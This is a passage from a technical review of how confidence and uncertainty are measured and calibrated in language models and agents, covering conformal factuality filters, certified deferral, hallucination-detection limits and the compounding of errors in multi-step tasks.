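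In theory, RLCR never favours a wrong answer over a right one, so the loss of accuracy needs another explanation. A model that often fails may learn to report confidence near zero. A right answer then earns almost nothing more than a wrong one, so training stops pushing the model to find it. With the margin, a right answer earns a full point more even at zero confidence. However, the 7B model became more accurate under RLCR on Natural Questions, though not on SimpleQA Verified.

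#### How much the training achieved

The margin reward raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699, which is stronger evidence that the model learned to judge its answers than the fall in ECE alone. Lowering all the model's confidence figures would also reduce ECE. Xuan and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling, which left AUROC unchanged and cut the 3B model's ECE only from 0.528 to 0.500. But they fixed the temperature at 1.5 in advance, and fitting it to graded examples, the usual practice, might have reduced ECE much more.

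For the 3B and 4B models, the margin reward produced an ECE nearly equal to the Brier score on all three sets of questions. The two are equal when every confidence figure is either 0% or 100%, so the models may have learned something closer to "sure" and "not sure" than a graded scale. That would make it hard for users to choose their own threshold.

Another comparison used MASH, a reward that penalizes excessive searching, but it did not reliably improve calibration. MASH lowered the 3B model's ECE only to 0.479. For Qwen3-4B, it raised ECE from 0.452 to 0.543 and cut accuracy from 45.7% to 36.3%.

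When Xuan and colleagues replaced the old copy of Wikipedia with live web search, the 3B model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 76.2% with either the usual reward or the margin reward. The margin reward still improved calibration for all three models, with the largest drop in ECE for Qwen3-4B, from 0.140 to 0.034. But discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved only for the 3B model and worsened for the other two, from 0.831 to 0.790 and from 0.825 to 0.765.

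The reward also improved the 3B model's calibration when it solved mathematics problems with code. Its ECE on MATH-500 fell from 0.151 to 0.057 with almost no change in accuracy. On AIME 2024, where the model solved about a fifth of the problems, its ECE fell only from 0.692 to 0.573, and it remained far too confident about the problems it failed to solve.

All of these results come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, tested on questions with short answers that a program can grade. Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how the effects change with model size. The contrast between search and code may well be different in a model that writes better programs and reads search results more critically.

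### Adding the tool's uncertainty to the model's

A model's confidence can also mislead because it leaves out the tool's uncertainty. Suppose a patient's treatment depends on whether they have diabetes. The model sends the patient's measurements to a classifier, which gives diabetes a probability of 60% but returns only the word "diabetes". The model then names the right treatment for diabetes every time it answers. Its answers have an entropy of 0, so it appears certain, even though the classifier gave the diagnosis a probability of only 60%.

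Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, propose adding the two uncertainties:

total ≈ entropy of the answer, given the tool's result + entropy of the tool's result.

The classifier's entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two outcomes, so the total is 0.67 instead of 0. If the classifier were 99% sure, the total would be 0.06.

The sum is an approximation. The exact formula also adds the uncertainty about which call the model will make, and it subtracts the uncertainty about the call and the result that would remain once the answer was known. These terms are hard to compute, and Lymperopoulos and Sarathy leave them out, assuming that the answer depends closely on the tool's result and that the question determines the call. The first assumption fails if patients with and without diabetes would receive the same treatment. The answer is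 then certain, but the sum is still 0.67.

They tested the sum on invented questions about flower types and diabetes, and on yes-or-no questions with retrieved Wikipedia passages. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which answers were right, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All columns use semantic entropy for the model's answers.

| Questions | Answer's entropy only | Tool's entropy only | Sum |
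|---|---|---|---|
| Flower types | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The sum did best in all three cases, but most of the improvement came from the tool's entropy. The test favoured the method, because the simulated classifier gave random results for half of the questions and came with known probabilities. Most search engines don't supply such probabilities, so for the retrieval test Lymperopoulos and Sarathy derived them from how closely each passage matched the question. A relevant passage can match closely and still be false, so an outdated page about a company's CEO could produce a low entropy.

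The approximation works worst for execution tools. An interpreter always returns the same result for the same program, so the entropy of its output is 0. The main uncertainty is whether the model wrote the right program, which the approximation leaves out. Suppose a model writes ten programs for the syrup problem and forgets to convert pounds to kilograms in three of them. Any one program returns a single dose, which the sum counts as certain. Running all ten would give 5.0 ml seven times and 11.0 ml three times, an entropy of 0.61.

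## What statistical methods can guarantee

A developer who has trained a model's confidence, or combined it with a tool's, still needs to know how often users will see a false answer. A good calibration score on a test set doesn't establish this, because it only measures performance on those questions. Suppose a model attaches 90% confidence to 100 test answers and 90 of them are right. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 82% to 95%, and users may ask harder questions than those in the test. Recalibrating the model with temperature scaling or Platt scaling improves calibration but provides no guarantee from a finite sample, as *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) points out.

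Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can guarantee that errors stay within a chosen limit. It uses graded examples to set a cut-off on a confidence score. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the score is, but a poor score makes the output less useful.

### From 99 graded answers to a cut-off

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted the idea to answers that make several claims. A language model splits each answer into claims, and the system scores each one. One of the paper's scoring methods counts how often the claim reappears when the model answers the same question five more times. The system then deletes every claim that scores at or below a cut-off.

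The method finds the cut-off from 99 answers whose claims someone has graded. For each answer, it records the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true. In the invented biography of Mary I, the wrong date for Edward VI's accession might score 0.62 and the unconfirmed claim about the tame fox 0.35. A cut-off of 0.35 would delete only the fox claim, while 0.62 would delete both, so the recorded value is 0.62, the score of the highest-scoring bad claim. An answer with no bad claims gets 0.

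The method then sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.80. When a new answer arrives, it keeps only the claims that score above 0.80. The probability that all the kept claims are true is at least 90%.

The proof is short. The new answer also has such a value, although nobody knows it yet. If the new answer is drawn in the same way as the graded ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th smallest graded value, and a cut-off of 0.80 then deletes every false claim. In general, with n graded answers and an error limit α, the cut-off is the value at rank

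⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers, a 95% target uses the 95th value and a 99% target uses the highest one. Any stricter target would require deleting everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, grading the claims by hand. About a quarter of the original biographies contained no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. It also raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points on both search questions and mathematics problems, removing a quarter of the claims from the former and a tenth from the latter.

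In one mathematics problem, the system deleted a wrong step and left a partial solution for the reader to finish. Deleting a step can also remove the basis for later ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to be coherent as well as true.

### Exchangeable cases and correct grades

The proof assumes that the graded answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have appeared in is equally likely. Drawing all the questions at random from the same stream is enough to satisfy this. Grading only the easy questions or changing the model after grading breaks the assumption.

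The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of graded answers. A developer usually grades one set and keeps the resulting cut-off, which may be too low. With 99 graded answers, the true rate for a given cut-off varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto measured a standard deviation of about 9 points when they repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, though part of that variation came from testing on only 25 answers.

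The grades must also be right. If the grader overlooks a false claim in 5% of the filtered answers, a guarantee that 90% will be graded error-free only ensures that 85% actually are. Mohri and Hashimoto did their own grading because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by paid annotators. Later studies needed thousands of grades and mostly used language models to produce them.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo check its own medical claims against reference answers. Physicians wrote the references for only 201 of the questions in one of the datasets, and language models wrote many of the other references, so a claim could pass the check without being medically correct.

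### Guarantees for each kind of question

Even if 90% of answers are free of errors overall, the rate can be much lower for some topics. If four fifths of the questions are about famous people, the overall rate is 90% when 95% of the answers about them are free of errors but only 70% of the answers about obscure people are. Cherian and colleagues found this pattern in biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, where reliability under a single cut-off varied with the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page.

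Ideally, a guarantee would be conditional, meaning that it would hold separately for every possible question. Earlier work proved that, without strong assumptions about the data, a method can achieve this only by returning nothing useful. A guarantee can, however, hold for each group in a fixed list. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately, so that the cut-off for medical questions is set using only graded medical questions. At a 90% target, each group needs at least nine graded answers, and with only nine, the cut-off is the highest value recorded. Cherian and colleagues use a form of regression that also handles overlapping groups, such as medical questions and questions from a particular website. In the biographies, it kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

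The second change lets the target probability that an answer contains no false claims vary from one answer to the next. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a short paragraph on how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at 90% deleted nearly all of it, but filtering at 63% kept almost all of it. The system therefore chooses a level for each answer that should keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level to the user. The levels are guaranteed to be calibrated within groups, so among answers reported at 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% are free of false claims. On the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85%.

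Cherian and colleagues also trained a score that combines four existing ones. At a fixed 90% target, it raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. For the biographies, where the scores were worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones, they allowed up to three false claims per answer in their main results.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that a varying level is unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which need a fixed limit. A hospital that can tolerate one bad answer in ten gains little from a 63% guarantee, even a well-calibrated one. They keep the target fixed, calibrate within groups and average the judgements of several language models. To account for errors adding up, their rule starts with the most probable claim and keeps adding claims while the product of their estimated probabilities stays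 above the cut-off. Three claims at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 have a product of 0.92, and a fourth at 0.80 would lower it to 0.74. They report that their method kept substantially more text than earlier methods.

### How much text survives

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. A system could therefore meet a 90% target by returning nothing for 90% of questions and false answers to the other 10%.

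Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this kind of guarantee on two small models that could search for documents up to three times before answering. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the dataset. Filtering with a 95% target raised the rate to 96–97%, meeting the target. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

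The worst case was GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers that still contained anything from 65% to 10%, while the share of these non-empty answers that were fully supported rose only from 70% to 72%.

Results were better in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), where the model controlled whether to search again. In the table, an answer is "left" if at least one of its claims remains.

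| Model and questions | Fully supported, no filter | Answers left, 90% target | Fully supported among these | Answers left, 95% target | Fully supported among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 80% | 89% | 36% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 51% | 85% | 17% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 78% | 88% | 39% | 93% |
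| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 51% | 82% | 21% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 73% | 87% | 60% | 95% |

Filtering made the remaining answers more reliable in every row. At the 95% target, GPT-6 Luna had fewer answers left than Llama 3.1 8B on all three datasets, even though it is a much newer model.

Raising the target from 90% to 95% removes so many more claims partly because each cut-off came from only 30 graded answers. The 90% target uses the 28th smallest value and the 95% target uses the highest, so a single false claim with a high score can set the cut-off for all answers. Grading more answers would make the cut-off less erratic.

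These methods would not fix the score itself, which multiplies the similarity between the search query and a retrieved passage by the similarity between the passage and the claim. The score measures whether a claim is on topic more than whether it is true. For example, the false claim "Edward VI became king in 1549" is very similar to a passage that gives the correct year, 1547.

Both studies used 60 questions per dataset. In both, the model that wrote the answers also graded the claims, so the true rates of support may be lower than reported.

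Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tried other scores, including ones from small models trained to judge whether a text supports a statement. These worked as well as asking a large language model and took a fraction of the computation. At high targets, however, filtering by any score they tested on biographies removed most of the true claims.

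### Changed models and added errors

Chen and colleagues also tested the filter when the cases were not exchangeable. They calibrated it on 50 human-graded examples written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was largest in mathematics. With some scores, the filter still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and these scores did not work consistently with other models.

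In a second test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones that a language model had written. Reliability fell sharply as the share rose. Adding enough of these false claims to the graded examples restored the guarantee but left far more answers empty. If the developer underestimated the share, which nobody knows in advance in real use, reliability stayed well below the target.

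Giving more weight to graded questions that resemble the new ones partly fixes this problem. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) did this and came closer to its target than the standard method did on MMLU exam questions from unfamiliar subjects. The weights can correct for a different mix of questions, but not for a kind of question that is missing from the graded set.

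### Certified deferral

If the limit applied to errors among the answers given, a system could not succeed just by withholding answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) provides such a limit for a simpler task, in which a model either answers a multiple-choice question or defers it to a person. The model states its confidence, and the system gives the answer only if that confidence reaches a threshold.

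Shen uses 200 graded questions to choose the threshold. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the answers the system would have given and the errors among them, then calculates the highest error rate compatible with those counts. Suppose the system would have given 29 answers at one threshold, all of them correct. If the true error rate were 10%, the probability of 29 correct answers out of 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

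Testing more thresholds raises the chance that one with too high an error rate passes by luck, so the procedure divides the allowed 5% chance by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, showing that one meets a 10% limit on the error rate requires 57 answers without an error, or at most 8 errors in 200.

Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge science questions and on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen could certify only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset at an error limit of 20%.

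| Model and questions | Questions answered | Errors among these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At an error limit of 10%, none of the models could be certified. Shen regards a refusal to certify as a useful sign that a model should not act alone. But a refusal may also just mean there is too little evidence. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC test questions correctly, well within the 20% error limit, and still received no certificate.

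The certificate assumes that later questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the 200. When Shen applied thresholds set on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. In the worst case, about half of the answers given were wrong. A company whose customers ask new kinds of questions would be in a similar position, and it could not tell from the certificate whether its error rate exceeded the limit.

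#### What recalibration cannot do

Shen also proves two limits on correcting a model's stated confidence. First, if a higher stated confidence always becomes a higher corrected one, the correction changes neither AUROC nor the available trade-offs between answering more questions and making fewer errors. This is because any group of answers that a threshold selects after the correction could have been selected by another threshold before it.

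The theorem requires no assumptions about the questions, and it applies exactly to temperature scaling and to Platt scaling with a positive slope. It does not cover methods that add information, such as a probe or further training. The theorem matters in practice because these models' stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66.

The second limit applies only to temperature scaling, which can move a confidence of 95% towards 50% but never below it. If every stated confidence is above 50% and accuracy is below 50%, the expected calibration error after temperature scaling must exceed the gap between 50% and the accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its error had to stay above 0.276, and the best temperature left it at 0.283. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the confidences down, reduced the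 error to 0.060. Overconfident models with low accuracy meet these conditions, and eight of the 22 combinations had errors close to this minimum.

### Whether hallucinations can be detected at all

Conformal prediction and certified deferral both allow a set rate of errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether an automatic detector could eventually reach a verdict that is always right.

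In this setup, the set of true statements is one of an infinite list of candidate sets. The detector is given the list but not told which set is correct. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each step, it outputs a verdict on whether the language model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict is always correct.

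Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists only if one can identify the right set from true statements alone. Research on language learning since the 1960s has shown that this is impossible for most lists of candidate sets.

A small example shows why. Statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The language model produces every statement, while the detector receives only true ones as examples. It first receives statement 1 again and again. Since this may be the only true statement, the detector must at some point report hallucination. It then receives statement 2 until it reports hallucination again, then statement 3, and so on. Over the whole sequence, the detector receives every statement, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector reported hallucination infinitely often.

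A detector does exist for the paper's own example, in which the possible sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. The greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far eventually identifies the right set. Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector works for this list, but this mistake does not affect the theorem.

#### What labelled errors change

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every such list if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector reports hallucination as soon as it receives a statement labelled "false" that the language model would produce. If the model has any error, that error eventually appears among the labelled statements, and if it has none, the detector never reports hallucination.

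Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. Conformal prediction also needs examples of false claims. If someone had removed the false claims from the 99 graded answers, every recorded value would be 0 and the cut-off would delete almost nothing.

Neither theorem closely describes a working fact-checker. Karbasi and colleagues assume unlimited time and computing power, error-free labels, and statements that are clearly true or false. They also leave out prompts, and the verdict covers everything a model might produce rather than one answer. These simplifications strengthen the negative result, because a task that is impossible with unlimited time and perfect data is no easier without them.

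But the theorem concerns detectors that must eventually stop making mistakes, whatever the truth turns out to be. It doesn't rule out one that catches 95% of false claims, or one that looks up a date in a reliable source. The positive result is even further from practice, because it assumes that every false statement will eventually be labelled, with no limit on how long that takes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs, and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

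## Long answers and tasks of many steps

The methods so far mostly judge one short answer at a time. But a research report written by a chatbot may contain hundreds of claims, and an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results) may need 50 steps to repair a program. With so many claims or steps, even a small chance of error in each one matters.

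### How errors add up

If 20 claims are each 97% likely to be true and their errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Under the same assumption, a task of 50 steps, each 99% likely to be correct, has a 61% chance of containing no errors.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 20 claims make up a biography, and each is correct 97% of the time. If the model's only mistake is confusing the person with a namesake, which it does 3% of the time, all 20 claims are false together and 97% of biographies are free of errors. If two errors never occur in the same biography, each claim is false in a different 3% of biographies, and only 40% are free of errors. In both cases, the average biography contains 0.6 false claims.

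Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general formula for two steps. If they succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both succeed with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Two steps at 90% both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent and 85.5% of the time if ρ is 0.5.

Multiplying the confidence figures for each step can therefore give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even if every figure is perfectly calibrated. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so 50% is the right confidence for each, and the product is 25%. But the whole task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

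For any number of steps, the exact probability that all of them succeed is the product of the probabilities that each step succeeds given that all earlier ones did. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps, because few runs get that far without an error. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only 81 of 1,000 reach the fiftieth step.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models tested, success at one step was positively correlated with success at earlier ones, so multiplying the average success rates understated the chance of completing every step without error. In chains of linked questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can still overstate its chance of success, because each confidence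 may be too high. The formulas also assume that errors can't be repaired, but many agents retry failed steps.

A single probability that everything in a report is true has little practical value, even if it is accurate. If a report makes 200 independent claims and each is 97% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.2%. Nearly every long report would get a figure close to zero, and the reader would still not know which claims to check.

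### Confidence for each claim

Scoring each claim separately can show readers which claims to check. But Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted around half of the claims in biographies, and UNIT-ref's lists of doubtful claims were little help in finding errors.

Separate scores also don't show how claims build on each other. Chen and colleagues, who used web search to check reasoning steps in *When the Chain Breaks*, therefore link each step to its premises. A language model splits the reasoning into sentences, sets aside those with nothing to check, and identifies the earlier statements each remaining sentence depends on. It then translates the inference into formulas, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows.

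In their example, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990 and then calculates 2025 − 1992. The subtraction is valid given that year, so a logic check alone would accept it. The web search can flag the year, and the links show that the final answer depends on it.

The links may be incomplete. Chen and colleagues chose their linking method because an earlier study found that models identify 90% of premises. If the omissions were independent, a chain of ten links would be complete only 35% of the time. Interviews with 16 users suggest that the system helps people find faulty steps in long reasoning, but interviews can't measure how many errors users would still miss.

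### Questions without one right answer

Many confidence measures treat disagreement between a model's answers as a sign of error. This works poorly when a question has several good answers. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and gives five correct answers equally often, each answer has a probability of 20% and the semantic entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61.

Unclear questions can instead lead to low entropy, because the model may pick one interpretation and give the same answer every time, even though the user meant something else.

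*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separated these effects with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and one lacks the information needed to answer it. For the last kind, only a request for clarification counted as correct. The experiment compared 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1.

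The table shows four of the measures. The score is 1 if a measure rejects wrong answers before right ones, and 0 if it does no better than rejecting answers at random. Sequence probability is the probability of the answer's tokens. Semantic density combines such probabilities with the similarity of several answers.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
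|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures scored lower on average when questions had several answers or were unclear. The models were about equally accurate on questions with one answer and questions with several, so greater difficulty does not explain the drop between those two kinds. For two of the smaller models, however, several measures scored slightly higher on questions with several answers.

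The models almost never asked for clarification. Their uncertainty was lower on unclear questions than on questions they got wrong, so a rule to abstain when uncertainty is high would let through many answers to unclear questions. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the uncertainty measures also did worse when questions were unclear or had several answers.

One response is to estimate separately whether a question is ambiguous. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and used an ambiguity label to choose between them. The labels improved error prediction, by more than 10 points out of 100 for some measures. They helped even on TriviaQA, where only about 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

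The label is hard to obtain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty measures could barely identify the ambiguous questions in one dataset, with AUROCs of 0.54 or 0.55. The model's internal features reached 0.71 to 0.73. A system that relied on these features would still often ask users to clarify a clear question, or fail to ask when it should.

A model can also list several answers, each with its own confidence, as in the method of Puri and colleagues. On a modified HotpotQA, where relevant paragraphs may be missing, the model's three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, compared with 22% for three separate runs of an ordinary RLCR model.

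### Agents that predict their own success

An agent's early mistake affects the evidence it sees later. If it misreads a bug report, it may open the wrong files and find details there that seem to confirm its diagnosis. It may also get no clear feedback until the task is over. Models were still far too confident about competition mathematics even when they had access to a code interpreter, and there each problem at least has one answer to check.

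*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. The average solution changes 107 lines in about four files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work, during it, and after seeing the finished code. The second agent had read-only access, so it could not look at the test results.

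In one version of the final review, the instructions told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

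All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Seeing the finished code did not improve their ability to distinguish successes from failures and may have worsened it, perhaps because a plausible solution obscures what makes the task hard. With 100 tasks, however, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance.

Looking for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT model only became less confident overall, by about the same amount for good and bad code. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates did far better, with an ECE of 0.01. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failed tasks, which suggests that the review found real faults. In one case, a reviewer gave a reasonable-looking one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because another part of the program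 would still leave out the new field, and the fix failed.

Agreement between models was little help in judging whether a prediction was right. Before starting, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Newer models have since replaced all three and probably solve more of the tasks, so the gap may have changed.

#### When confidence becomes informative

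Agents did much better at judging finished research tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters answered hard questions by searching the web. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85.

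Halfway through a task, the average AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.60, and the other measures were no better. The average for stated confidence was still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were complete. Combining five measures in a trained classifier did not help.

Li and colleagues' proposed explanation is that agents often change direction. In one task, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, and then for the laureate's school, with 60%, but it later abandoned both searches. It found the right man only when it combined the two clues, and its confidence rose to 95%.

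On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, 87% of runs included at least one such change, and the average number of changes was 8.5. Just before the last change, confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 over the next five steps. This supports the explanation, although an agent near the end of a task would know more in any case.

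The type of task may explain why these agents judged their finished work so much better than the coding agents did. A reviewer can compare a proposed answer to a search question with each clue in the question, but a program can look right and still fail a test that the reviewer never sees.

#### Training on the final outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state at each step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, made six attempts at each task in ALFWorld. The reward used the Brier score, in four variants, to compare the confidence at every step with the final outcome. A control version earned a reward only for completing the task and writing its confidence in the right format.

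| Measure | Untrained | Control | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC within the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |

The rise in AUROC is better evidence than the fall in ECE that the agent learned something. Failed attempts were longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to that share, and an agent that always reported 5.7% would have had an ECE near zero.

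The agent learned mainly which tasks it would fail. The last row compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, where difficulty can't explain the difference, and training brought no clear gain on that comparison. In a second text game, TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. A developer could use such confidence to decide which tasks to give an agent, but has less reason to use it to stop a particular attempt.

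Other researchers estimate confidence from the record of the run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes using the token probabilities of every action, not only the last one. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from a model's internal features when it chose an action and from how those features changed over the run. On tasks in Bash, SQL and Python with three open models, this consistently predicted success better than measures based on the generated text.

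Such methods need to be compared with a simple baseline. In runs of up to 50 steps with four models, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a predictor that used only the step number. Averaging over a whole run also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Long tasks consist largely of easy steps, so it matters how consistently models get easy things right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models without tools on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, which may differ in names, text order or image layout. At least three of four people had solved the original question in each group.

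Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate the chance of success on one try, on four tries, and on all 16 tries when a model answers each of the four variants four times.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
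| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The first five models average 86% in the last column. GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 tries right 92.4% of the time, but would do so only 70% of the time if the tries were independent. Its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it almost always gets wrong.

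Repeated runs can miss errors that a model makes every time. Four tries by GPT-6.2 Astra include both right and wrong answers on only 0.4% of the questions, but all four are wrong on 2.1%. Asking again exposes those errors only if the wrong answers differ from one another. Repetition is more informative for the weaker GPT-6 Luna, whose four tries are mixed on 24.5% of the questions and all wrong on 14.6%.

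In groups of four closely related questions, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and in most groups with a failure, it failed just one. A developer who sees an automated task succeed once therefore has little evidence that it will succeed on the next, slightly different input. Similarly, a model used as a checker may judge one claim correctly and a similar one incorrectly.

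A second model may not help either, because different models often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

Models probably fail less often on everyday questions than on this test, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. More than half of the questions include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Longer reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score for all 16 tries rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

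### Checking steps, splitting tasks and calling a person

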